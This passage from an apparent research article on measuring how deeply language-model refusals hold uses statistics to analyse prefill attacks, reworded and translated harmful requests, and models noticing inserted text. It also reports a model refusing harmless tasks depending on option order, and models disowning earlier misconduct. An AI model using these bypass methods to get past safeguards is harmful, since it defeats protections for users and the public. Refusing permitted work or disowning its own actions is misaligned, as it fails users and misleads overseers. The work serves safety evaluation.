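Models with the same $p$ can also differ in how much their safety depends on their opening words. Suppose model A leaves the refusal in 1% of replies and 1% of those end in harm, while model B leaves it in only 0.01% of replies but then always does harm. Both have a $p$ of 0.01%, so both have a $(1-p)^n$ chance of surviving $n$ attempts, and even a perfectly estimated survival curve could not distinguish them. But if someone found a way to make both models leave the refusal every time, and they then carried on as before, A would do harm in 1% of replies and B in all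 of them.

Repeated sampling can separate $e$ from $h$ if the judge also records replies that neither refuse nor do harm. Broadwater reports enough detail to do this for two models, treating every reply that the judge labelled safe as a refusal. Each model gave 9,000 replies at temperature 0.

| Model | Leaves the refusal, $e$ | Harmful completions, $p$ | Harmful once it has left, $h = p/e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
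| Gemma 3N E4B | 19.5% | 5.36% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.72% | 1.26% | 74% |

Gemma left the refusal about 11 times as often as GPT-OSS but did harm only about four times as often, because GPT-OSS was much more likely to do harm when it left the refusal. This comparison depends on whether gibberish counts as leaving the refusal. The table excludes gibberish, which made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS's replies and almost none of Gemma's. Including it raises GPT-OSS's $e$ to 7.8% and lowers its $h$ to 16%, below Gemma's.

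Averages over many prompts can also hide the most dangerous ones. Suppose a model leaves the refusal on 10% of attempts at a mild prompt and does harm in 10% of those cases. On a severe prompt it leaves the refusal on only 0.1% of attempts, but 90% of those end in harm. After 100,000 attempts at each, the evaluator has 10,000 failed refusals from the mild prompt and 100 from the severe one. Dividing all 1,090 harmful completions by all 10,100 failed refusals gives an $h$ of about 11%, although the average of the two prompts' values is 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator has to estimate $h$ separately for each prompt, or at least for groups of similar prompts.

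That takes many attempts when refusals are reliable. If a refusal fails once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 100,000 attempts to see ten failures. If none of the ten led to harm, the 95% upper limit on $h$ would still be 26%. Adding up the probabilities of compliant openings, as Kapoor and colleagues did, can estimate $e$ with far fewer samples, but $h$ depends on what the model writes next, which an evaluator can observe directly by forcing a compliant opening.

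## What does starting the model past its refusal recover?

A language model continues whatever text its turn already contains, even if someone else wrote that text. An evaluator can therefore skip the refusal by writing the opening of a compliant reply into the model's turn. Researchers call the inserted text a prefill. They usually take a long harmful answer from another model whose safeguards they have broken, use its first $k$ tokens as the prefill, and record whether the tested model goes on to help or refuses.

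Every run that starts the model past its refusal shows what happens once the refusal has failed. Evaluators would rarely see this by sending plain requests to a model that refuses reliably.

### One forced length per prompt

A harmful completion after 25 forced tokens shows that the prompt's depth is at most 25, though the model might also have given way after three. A return to refusal suggests that the depth is above 25, but not how far above. Statisticians call observations like these current-status data. As Groeneboom (2025), in *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring*, defines them, each case has an unobserved value $X_i$ (here the depth) and an inspection time $T_i$ (here the forced length), and the analyst sees only

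$$(T_i, \Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = \mathbf{1}\{X_i \le T_i\}$$

*Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid* (Tang, Banerjee and Kosorok, 2012) gives the example of mice exposed to a carcinogen. Researchers kill a fixed number of mice each day and look for tumours, so they learn only whether each mouse had developed a tumour by the day it died. The Kaplan–Meier method doesn't work here because it requires the onset times of at least some of the tumours.

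The standard analysis assumes that inspection times are independent of the values being inspected. An evaluator can ensure this by randomly assigning opening lengths to prompts. Reserving the longest openings for the prompts that look hardest to break would make long openings seem safer than they are.

Applying the method to refusals also assumes that a prompt that draws a harmful response at one length would draw one at every longer length. A mouse with a tumour on day 3 still has it on day 10, but a model that complies after 5 forced tokens might refuse after 10, perhaps because the longer opening makes the harm more obvious. Without this assumption, the share of harmful responses at length $k$ is only a lower bound on the share of prompts with depths up to $k$.

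Unlike a mouse, a prompt can be tested many times. With 240 runs, an evaluator can test 240 prompts once each or 40 prompts at six lengths each. The first option covers more kinds of request, but the second shows directly whether any prompt fails at a short length and survives a longer one. If none does, each prompt's depth must lie between two neighbouring lengths, and the evaluator can get the curve by simple counting. Estimation is harder if each prompt is tested twice, at lengths that vary from prompt to prompt. Groeneboom notes that the large-sample behaviour of the standard estimate is still unknown in general for that design.

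### Fitting a curve that never falls

Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator gives 240 prompts one forced length each, with 40 prompts at every length.

| Forced tokens | Harmful completions, out of 40 | Harmful share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 8 | 20% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 25 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 24 | 60% | 57.5% |
| 100 | 22 | 55% | 57.5% |

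If $F(k)$ is the share of prompts with a depth of at most $k$, it cannot fall as $k$ rises. The raw shares do fall, from 20% to 15% and from 60% to 55%. With different prompts at each length, chance alone could easily produce dips this small. The fitted values are the ones that make the data most probable while never falling. With $n_k$ prompts and $z_k$ harmful completions at length $k$, they maximise

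$$\prod_k F(k)^{z_k}\,\bigl(1-F(k)\bigr)^{n_k - z_k} \qquad \text{subject to } F(0) \le F(5) \le \dots \le F(100)$$

The evaluator can do this calculation by hand. Whenever a group has a lower share of harmful completions than the group before it, the evaluator merges the two and uses their combined share, repeating this until the shares never decrease. The groups at 5 and 10 tokens together have 14 harmful completions out of 80, or 17.5%. Those at 50 and 100 have 46 out of 80, or 57.5%. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) proved in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* that this method, now known as pooling adjacent violators, gives the maximum likelihood estimate.

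The fitted share of prompts that have failed is 17.5% at 10 forced tokens and 50% at 25, so the estimated median depth is more than 10 tokens and at most 25. At 100 tokens, 42.5% of prompts have not failed, so their depths are right-censored at 100. The estimated hazard between 10 and 25 tokens is 39%, meaning that 39% of the prompts that would survive 10 forced tokens would fail by 25 ((50 − 17.5) / 82.5 = 0.39).

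The upper end of the median's range is much less certain than the lower end. At 25 tokens, there were 20 failures out of 40, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 66% for the failure rate. Even when the groups at 50 and 100 tokens are merged, the interval is about 47% to 68%, so a median above 100 tokens would still fit the data.

The estimate has no failures between 5 and 10 tokens only because the evaluator merged those groups, so flat stretches like this one are not evidence that the model is safe there. According to *Bayesian Nonparametric Bivariate Survival Regression for Current Status Data* (2020), estimates of this kind from moderate samples tend to put most of the probability near the ends of the observed range, which can make them hard to interpret.

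Using a few lengths with many prompts at each reduces this problem. Tang and colleagues show that the fitted values then behave like ordinary proportions, so halving the error takes about four times as many prompts. If every prompt has its own length, halving the error takes about eight times as many.

These 240 runs show much of the curve, but only because the evaluator forced 200 of the replies past the point where the model would have refused. The 500 immediate refusals gave no information about the curve beyond zero.

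### The measured curves

The two best-known curves come from testing the same prompts with forced openings of many lengths. In the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, the share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero with no forced tokens to over 50%. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found the same upward trend with 100 requests from AdvBench, another benchmark of harmful requests.

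Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer openings. They trained a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then started other models' replies with up to 2,500 tokens from these answers. On AdvBench, a 25-token opening cut the refusal rate of several open models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, to below 25% after 100 tokens and between about 0% and 15% at greater lengths.

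Training can change how often a model refuses after a forced start. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to break off harmful answers and refuse, as Qi and colleagues had proposed. After 500 forced tokens, it still refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. But 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions cut its refusal rate at 100 forced tokens from 90% to 10%. A depth estimate therefore applies only to the exact version of the model tested.

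An evaluator also needs to test opening lengths that the developer did not train on. Xie and colleagues train models to refuse after harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. Testing such a model only at 25 tokens would measure refusal at a length it was trained on, and its refusal rate might drop at slightly longer lengths.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports a broader study by the safety organisation FAR.AI. It covers 50 models with public weights and uses 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Every model gave harmful help after some forced openings, and most did so for nearly every request when a single successful attempt was enough to count. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, though some reasoning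 models were more robust.

Struppek and colleagues tried 115 forced openings on each request. They also sent each request 115 times without a forced opening, because repetition alone can produce failures. A model that gives harmful help on 1% of independent attempts has a 69% chance of doing so at least once in 115. Comparing the forced openings with a single plain request would therefore have overstated their effect. A few models gave harmful help with many of the requests even without a forced opening, but forced openings raised the rate in every model family.

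These results are strong evidence that forced openings defeat the refusals of current open models. But they can't be plotted against the length of the opening, because the openings also varied in content and the count includes only the best result for each request.

### What counts as giving way

The studies also disagree about what they are counting.

| Study | A run or request counts as a failure if |
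|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4 judges the output harmful |
| Zhang and colleagues | A keyword search finds no refusal in the next 50 tokens |
| Struppek and colleagues | Two judge models both find strong help with the harmful request |

Suppose that after 25 forced tokens, a model refuses within 50 tokens in 8 runs out of 100, refuses later or gives only vague generalities in 30, and gives real help in 62. A keyword search of those 50 tokens would count 92% of the runs as compliance, although only 62% are harmful. The "below 10%" figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating $h$, the chance of a harmful completion once a reply has left the refusal. Keyword searches can also miss refusals, as Kashif and colleagues found, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

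A broad definition of refusal can include harmful replies. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* counts cautionary language as well as outright refusals in its tests that force the opening of the model's reply. A reply that warns the user and then answers the harmful request in full could count as a refusal under that rule, so the paper measures harmfulness separately.

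An evaluator who forces the first 2,500 tokens of a 3,500-token answer has already supplied most of the harmful instructions. If the judge reads the whole reply, it may call the reply harmful even if the model added nothing. Struppek and colleagues avoided this by showing their judges only the request and the model's continuation, but their method doesn't measure how much the continuation would help someone who already has the forced text.

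### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhang and colleagues found signs that their models still detected harm even after they had stopped refusing. They inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a reply, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal state at that point. The probe flagged close to 100% of harmful replies at every length up to 2,500 tokens.

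That figure is probably too favourable. The harmful examples used to train the probe came from the same altered GPT model as the openings used to test it, while the harmless examples came from other sources, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. But it did not rely on style alone. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on replies that the tested models wrote themselves under prompt attacks. For Gemma-2-9B, it cut the average attack success rate on AdvBench from 76.5% to 2%, and it rarely flagged harmless replies.

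Inserting the marker without any probe also made many models stop and refuse. For Claude Sonnet 4, a similar insertion restored the refusal rate to at least 90% at all tested lengths. So the model could still refuse deep into a harmful answer, but seldom did so while continuing the answer uninterrupted. Forced openings may work mainly through this tendency to continue. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a small base model, which had no safety training to suppress, depended on the opening in much the same way.

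Recognizing harm doesn't by itself increase safety depth, which counts harmful completions. A model that recognizes the harm at its 2,500th token but continues anyway has already failed. Recognition could still make a service safer if the provider checks the model's internal state during the reply and cuts the reply off. The service would then have greater safety depth than the model alone, and an evaluator could report both. For a model with public weights, only the model's own depth is dependable, because anyone running it can turn the check off, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

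### Would the model have started that way?

The chance of a harmful completion in one attempt is $p = e \times h$, where $e$ is the chance of leaving the refusal. Forcing an opening seems to measure $h$ directly, but $h$ is an average over the openings that the model writes when it doesn't refuse:

$$h = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{leaves the refusal})\; h(o)$$

Here $h(o)$ is the chance of a harmful completion after opening $o$. A test with one forced opening measures $h(o)$ for that opening only. Suppose that 90% of a model's non-refusing replies start with a cautious general discussion, which ends in harm 5% of the time, and the other 10% start with an eager promise to help, which ends in harm 80% of the time. The true $h$, averaged over both openings, is 12.5%. An evaluator who forced the eager opening would measure 80%, and their estimate of $p$ would be more than six times too high.

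To estimate $h$ properly, the evaluator should force openings that the model would have written itself. The model computes each token from the text so far, so under the same settings it continues a forced opening just as it would continue an identical one of its own. An evaluator could search for likely non-refusing openings, as Kapoor and colleagues did, then sample from them in proportion to their probabilities and let the model finish each one. If the search found all the openings that matter, the share of these responses that ended in harm would estimate $h$ with far less computation than sampling until the model happened not to refuse. For a model that reasons before it replies, the evaluator would also have to supply reasoning that could have led to the forced opening.

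The evaluator may instead want to know what happens when an attacker writes the opening. How often the model would have written that opening itself is then irrelevant, so the evaluator can reasonably test with text from another model, provided that attackers would use similar text.

### When the model notices the inserted text

When the opening comes from another model, the model continuing it may also detect that the text is not its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to tell its own past output from text that someone inserted or altered. If a model refuses because it has detected the insertion, the test will overstate how well it would recover from a harmful opening it wrote itself.

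A model may reject harmful text simply because it is harmful, so Wang and colleagues measured this ability with harmless choices, such as between independent and big-budget video games. They started with 1,527 questions and, for each model, kept those it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its reply, or in a complete earlier turn.

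The study counted a model as resisting if it moved away from the position in the inserted text, and as detecting the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it said that some of its earlier text was not its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that went against its preferences, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With inserted reasoning, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text) was 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It resisted 48.6% of these insertions. Under the strongest questioning the researchers tried, it detected 95% of them.

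Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08) across all the models, types of insertion and directions of argument. When Wang and colleagues wrote the start of Opus 4.5's reply, the closest match to a forced-opening test, the model detected the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual answer without detecting the insertion. Differences in writing style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's usual preference mainly affected resistance.

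This makes it difficult to correct a depth estimate for prefill awareness. Suppose that 39% of forced openings lead to harm and that the model detects 35% of all forced openings. If the model always refused after detecting one, 39 / 65, or 60%, of undetected openings would lead to harm. But a model may detect an insertion and continue anyway, so an evaluator cannot assume that detection always led to refusal. It would be better to record detection and refusal for each run and compare the refusal rates with and without detection. Even that comparison could mislead, because more harmful openings might be both easier to detect and more likely to make the model refuse again.

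Some refusals that follow detection are valid test results, because someone who writes openings for an open model would meet the same resistance. This resistance provides some protection against that person, but none when the model leaves its refusal by chance, because there is then no foreign text to notice.

### Conflicting evidence on awareness

Wang and colleagues gave models half-finished runs in which the earlier turns described misconduct, let them continue, and then asked whether those earlier turns were their own. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the runs. The researchers had no similar misconduct that Opus 4.5 had really produced, so there was no control group. Its balanced accuracy would be 94% if it never disowned its own misconduct, but only 50%, no better than guessing, if it disowned its own just as often.

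Opus 4.5 could plausibly disown almost any earlier turn. On a set of software repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the earlier turns, including most of those from its own successful runs. Some other models were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones. The 88% is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion, but it does show that the model readily distances itself from misconduct when asked.

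In April 2026, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, reported low prefill awareness in four newer models in the UK AI Security Institute's test with half-finished runs. The models were Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Kirk and Souly worked on both studies, and the two papers define prefill awareness in much the same way, so the definition is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

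The choice of models could explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues' main results came from Opus 4.5, which was not among the four models in the April study. The inserted text may also matter, since Kirk and colleagues revised their runs repeatedly to make them realistic, and Wang and colleagues found that even small flaws can reveal an insertion. In one test, the evaluation software, Inspect, had added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

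Even for a single model, measured awareness depends heavily on the test used. In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced individual turns in ordinary conversations. When asked about a turn, Opus 4.6 distinguished the replacements from the originals fairly well, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When models were only told to continue, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

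The two papers are compatible because awareness can be low in realistic runs and still be substantial when the inserted text is out of character or the evaluator asks the right question. In a forced-opening test, an evaluator should be wary of treating a model's silence as evidence that it noticed nothing. Searching the replies for complaints about tampering would help less than adding a control group in which the model continues its own text, matching the inserted text to the model's style, and removing stray formatting.

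### Which models still accept a prefill

Providers of commercial models decide whether customers can write the start of a reply, called a prefill. Anthropic once promoted this option, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for uses such as skipping introductions and keeping to a format. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies.

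Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a note from a software company that had to adapt its product, dates the change to Claude 4.6. Anthropic's migration guide says that requests with a prefill return an error on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that prefills that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 can also fail on Haiku 5.5, released in October. The same notes give November 30, 2026, as the scheduled retirement date for Sonnet 4.5, one of the older models.

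Under another restriction, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, users of the newest models can no longer freely edit the messages around a record of the model's reasoning and then continue the conversation. This applies to new accounts for some models and to every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says the rule is meant to stop others from copying its models' abilities by training on their reasoning, but it could also complicate tests that alter earlier parts of a conversation.

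These restrictions make a refusal that gives way after a few forced tokens less dangerous in such a service than in an open model. They don't change how many forced tokens the refusal can withstand, and a thief who obtained the weights could force any opening. The developer can still run these tests internally and could give selected evaluators the same access. Without that access, an outside evaluator of the newest Claude models has to work mainly by changing the user's request.

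## What does rewording the request recover?

A model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another with the same meaning. An evaluator can therefore send several rewordings of each harmful request and compare the replies. If the model refuses every version, its refusal probably depends on the meaning of the request. If it answers some, the refusal depends at least partly on the wording.

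The evaluator should fix all the wordings of each request before seeing any replies. Otherwise, earlier refusals will influence later wordings, and the result will partly measure how persistent the writer was. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) fixed five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Safety-trained models often refuse to rewrite harmful requests, so the researchers used translation software and simple rules to produce every variant except the indirect questions. They sent identical text to five models at a temperature of 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies. Its labels closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of 185 replies, including those in Chinese.

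### Same average, different risk

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 requests in ten wordings each, and 50 of the 1,000 replies (5%) are harmful completions. If every wording of every request has the same 5% chance of producing a harmful completion, the chance that a request produces at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. But if all 50 come from five requests that produce harmful completions in every wording, only 5% of the requests ever produce one.

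Counting the harmful completions for each request can distinguish these cases. In the even case, about 60 requests would have none, 32 would have one, 7 would have two and 1 would have three. In the concentrated case, 95 would have none and 5 would have ten. Reporting only the 5% average hides this difference, so the report should also include the spread between requests.

If $p_i$ is the chance that a random wording of request $i$ produces harm, the share of requests that produce harm at least once in $m$ wordings is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^m$. Putting the average $p_i$ into this formula gives the highest value the share could have, which is 40% in the example. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns more generally that averaging success rates across requests before applying the formula for repeated attempts usually gives a different answer from averaging afterward.

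The spread also affects how much evidence the 1,000 replies provide. A standard measure of it is the intraclass correlation, $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) / \bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average rate. It is 0 in the even case and 1 in the concentrated case. For estimating the average, $n$ requests in $m$ wordings each are worth about as much as

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. That is 1,000 in the even case, 100 in the concentrated case and 182 if $\rho$ is 0.5. The margin of error around the 5% is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 independent prompts, but 4.3 points with 100. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of biomedical safety, has 480 prompts, but they are 20 versions each of only 24 scenarios. It therefore calculates a rate for each scenario and bases its uncertainty on those 24 rates.

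Zhou and colleagues' results fall between the two extremes. The last column below shows the share of requests that would have produced harm at least once if failures across wordings were independent.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | At least one of five | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
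| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 58% |

Averaged over the five wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful completions less often than DeepSeek-V3 (10.2% against 15.7%). But Gemini gave a harmful completion to at least one wording for more of the requests, because DeepSeek's harmful completions were mostly for the same requests across wordings. Which model looks safer depends on whether a user will try one wording or several.

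No single wording was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the original for each model, and only six of the 20 differences were statistically significant. Five of these were decreases in harm. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which gave harmful completions more often in Chinese. An evaluator could not have found most of the extra failures by switching to any one wording.

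Average refusal rates can also hide inconsistent refusals of harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts, made by rewording each of 2,000 originals in five ways. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of them. The researchers scored each refusal by how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the most similar prompts it accepted. By this measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. But the score also rises when the prompts themselves are less alike, so a high score may partly mean that the model accepted no very similar prompts.

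### Wording or chance?

A model that samples its replies may refuse one wording and answer another by chance. If every wording of a request has a 50% chance of being answered, ten wordings will almost always produce a mix of refusals and answers, even though the wording makes no difference.

To check whether replies changed without rewording, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 requests went from a safe reply to a harmful one. With the four rewordings, 9.2% of requests did so for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek, so the wording must have caused nearly all of these changes. Rewording also made the five models refuse 6% to 18% of harmless prompts that they had answered in the original wording.

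Other models are less predictable. *The Instability of Safety* tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts and labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Even at a temperature of 0, the label changed between random seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts, and at a temperature of 1 it changed for 13% to 24%. For one model, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at a temperature of 0. For such models, an evaluator should send each wording several times and check whether replies vary more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

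Sometimes the effect of wording is too large to be chance. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with even odds, and excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because so many calls ended in refusal. In one task, the model had to choose between two sets of rules for how many decisions an AI system could make without human review. It refused in 89% of calls when the gamble came first, but in only 1% when the certain outcome came first. If each order made up half of the calls, the average would be 45%, which is far from the rate for either order.

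Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of their roughly 18,000 calls each. Opus 5.5 also refused up to a third of calls for some gambles that had no story attached, so the subject of the task cannot explain all the refusals. The refusals arrived as a code from a safety filter, without a reason, and the researchers could not investigate further. The sensitivity to order may therefore come from the filter rather than the model. Nothing in these tasks was harmful, so the refusals are weak evidence about the model's safety depth, but they show how much a refusal can depend on something irrelevant.

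### Letting answered wordings stand in for refused ones

A mixture of refusals and answers is useful because it can satisfy positivity, the condition that every kind of prompt has some chance of being answered. If a model refuses six wordings of a request and answers four, the evaluator can use the four answers to estimate what the model would have written for the other six. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, between 15% and 18% of requests produced such a mixture for the two GPT models, and 39% did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

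The substitution assumes that the wording affects whether the model refuses but not what it writes when it answers. In the task with the 89% refusal rate, an evaluator could use the choices that Opus 5.5 made when the certain outcome came first, since it answered 99% of those calls. But the order might also have changed the choice. In a similar task, Mikaelson and colleagues measured the certain payment that each model treated as equal to a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. Reversing the order changed this payment by 0.95 tokens for Opus 5 but did not change it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

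In ordinary use, a model can also refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched records of real conversations with 15 models for nearly identical opening messages that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. One message appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. The study used such cases to estimate whether refusals drive users away. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for precise estimates, a refusal made the user about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message.

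These results are about users, not safety depth, but an evaluator could use the same kind of matching. Sending identical messages under the same settings amounts to asking again, although a single answer is very little evidence. The approach works worst for the models that refuse most reliably. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the messages with some sign of risk, and nearly half had an estimated refusal chance above 90%. This left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate, so Kireyev excluded the model from the main results.

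Messages that are merely similar may differ in some way that the matching did not account for. To see how much this could matter, Kireyev used a sensitivity analysis developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. It calculates the factor, $\Gamma$, by which a hidden difference would have to multiply the odds of refusal within a matched pair to overturn the result. A $\Gamma$ of 1 means either message was equally likely to be the refused one, while a $\Gamma$ of 3 means one of them could have had a 75% chance. In six of the 13 combinations, only a $\Gamma$ above 3 would overturn the result. In some others, a small hidden difference would be enough, often because there were few informative pairs.

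An evaluator can use similar reasoning to put limits on harm. Let $a$ be the harmful share among answered prompts and $q$ the share among refused ones if the refusals were removed. Suppose the odds of refusal differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ between prompts that would lead to harm and prompts that would not. Because an odds ratio is the same in both directions, it follows that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a} \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-q} \;\le\; \Gamma\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

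In the earlier example, a model answered 40 of 1,000 prompts, and a quarter of the answers were harmful. If $\Gamma$ is 3, $q$ is between 10% and 50%, and between about 11% and 49% of the answers would be harmful if the model answered all 1,000 prompts. This range is much narrower than the worst-case range of 1% to 97%.

However, a factor of 3 may be far too low for a model trained to refuse harmful requests. If it refuses 99% of the prompts that would lead to harm and 80% of the others, the odds of refusal are 99 to 1 and 4 to 1, so $\Gamma$ is about 25 and $q$ could be as high as 89%. Rewording helps only if it makes a smaller $\Gamma$ believable, which is easier when all the prompts being compared ask for the same thing.

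### Is it still the same request?

Rewording can change what a request asks for or why the user seems to want it, and it can also make the request unreadable. In *SORRY-Bench*, an early large study of wording, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote 440 harmful requests in 20 ways and tested eight models on the rewritten requests. Phrasing a request as a question made six of the models slightly less likely to help. Using technical terms made all eight more likely to help, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Adding persuasion had a much larger effect, up to 67 points, but it also gives the model new reasons to comply, which changes the apparent intent.

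Most of the models could not understand requests written in code and replied with nonsense, which the study counted as refusal. Translating requests into Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi raised the rate of help from Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-3.5 by 20 to 60 points. It lowered the rate by 20 to 58 points for Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, which struggled with these languages. If an evaluator counts confusion as refusal, a less capable model can appear to have greater safety depth. The judge therefore needs a separate label for replies that show the model did not understand.

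Zhou and colleagues had their judge check whether each rewording kept the intent of the original. Between 92% and 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions passed, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. DeepSeek's rate of harmful completions fell from 18.9% with the original wording to 6.8% with indirect questions. Part of that drop may be because the rewording made some requests milder.

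Leaving out the rewordings that failed the check made little difference to the overall result. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that produced harm in at least one wording fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. The judge also graded every reply against the original request, so a harmless answer to a milder question would not count as harm. But the same model judged both intent and harm, so its mistakes on the two could be related.

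Automatic similarity measures take less work than human review but are less reliable. Anonto and colleagues required each rewording to score at least 0.60 for similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, and limited how many characters it could share with the original. One of Kireyev's matched pairs scored 0.90 on a comparable scale, although the refused message was about cursing at neighbours and the answered one was about destroying someone's house. Software can remove obvious failures, but people should check at least a sample of the rest.

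### Counting rewordings

Safety depth measured in rewordings depends on the order in which the evaluator tries them. If only one of nine works, the depth could be anything from 1 to 9.

One solution is to average over all possible orders. If $k$ of a request's $m$ wordings produce harm, the chance that $j$ of them chosen at random produce none is

$$\binom{m-k}{j} \Big/ \binom{m}{j}$$

If a request fails in two of ten wordings, testing three of the ten chosen at random has a 47% chance of missing both failures. Zhou and colleagues did an equivalent calculation for their five versions. On average, testing one version chosen at random revealed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, testing two revealed 73%, and testing three revealed 85%. They caution that these figures describe only their own list, because the five versions are not a sample from any defined population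 of wordings. Adding a tenth paraphrase that resembles the other nine would lengthen the scale without making the test much harder.

Another solution is to choose a scale with a meaningful order and check that the wordings follow it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness and had model judges and people confirm both the intent and the order, although the people separated the two most explicit levels less consistently. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of needless refusals, orders wordings by their distance from the original meaning. The closest versions keep every entity, event and action, the next may drop one, and the most distant may drop several. This order is clear but would suit harmful requests badly, because the dropped element might be the one that made the request harmful.

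As with repeated attempts, the evaluator should set the maximum number of wordings in advance and not give up early on requests that seem hopeless. Stopping at the first harmful completion then causes no problem for a survival curve, but it distorts the success rate. If each wording has a 10% chance of producing harm and the evaluator always continues until one does, one success divided by the number of wordings tried averages about 26%.

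When an evaluator writes each new version of the request in response to the last refusal, the chance of success can change from one version to the next, and another evaluator would probably write different versions.

If the model refuses every wording, the depth of that request is still right-censored at the end of the list of wordings. The 26% upper limit for ten refusals in a row would apply to the share of wordings that produce harm only if the evaluator had drawn the ten at random from a defined set. The rates Zhou and colleagues report imply that each GPT model refused at least 70% of the requests in all five wordings, which leaves the evaluator with no answer to examine for those requests.

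## What do partial tasks recover?

An agent works through a task in steps, so an evaluator may learn more than whether it refuses. Evaluators have used this in three ways. They record the step at which an agent refuses, which shows whether it can still stop after starting. They give it a benign twin, a harmless task that needs the same skills and steps, which shows what it can do. They also give it a half-finished run, which shows whether it continues a harmful task that it did not begin.

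### Recording when an agent refuses

At any moment, a run on a harmful task is in one of four states: not started, under way, refused, or harmfully completed. A run that fails or reaches its step limit counts as still under way when observation ends.

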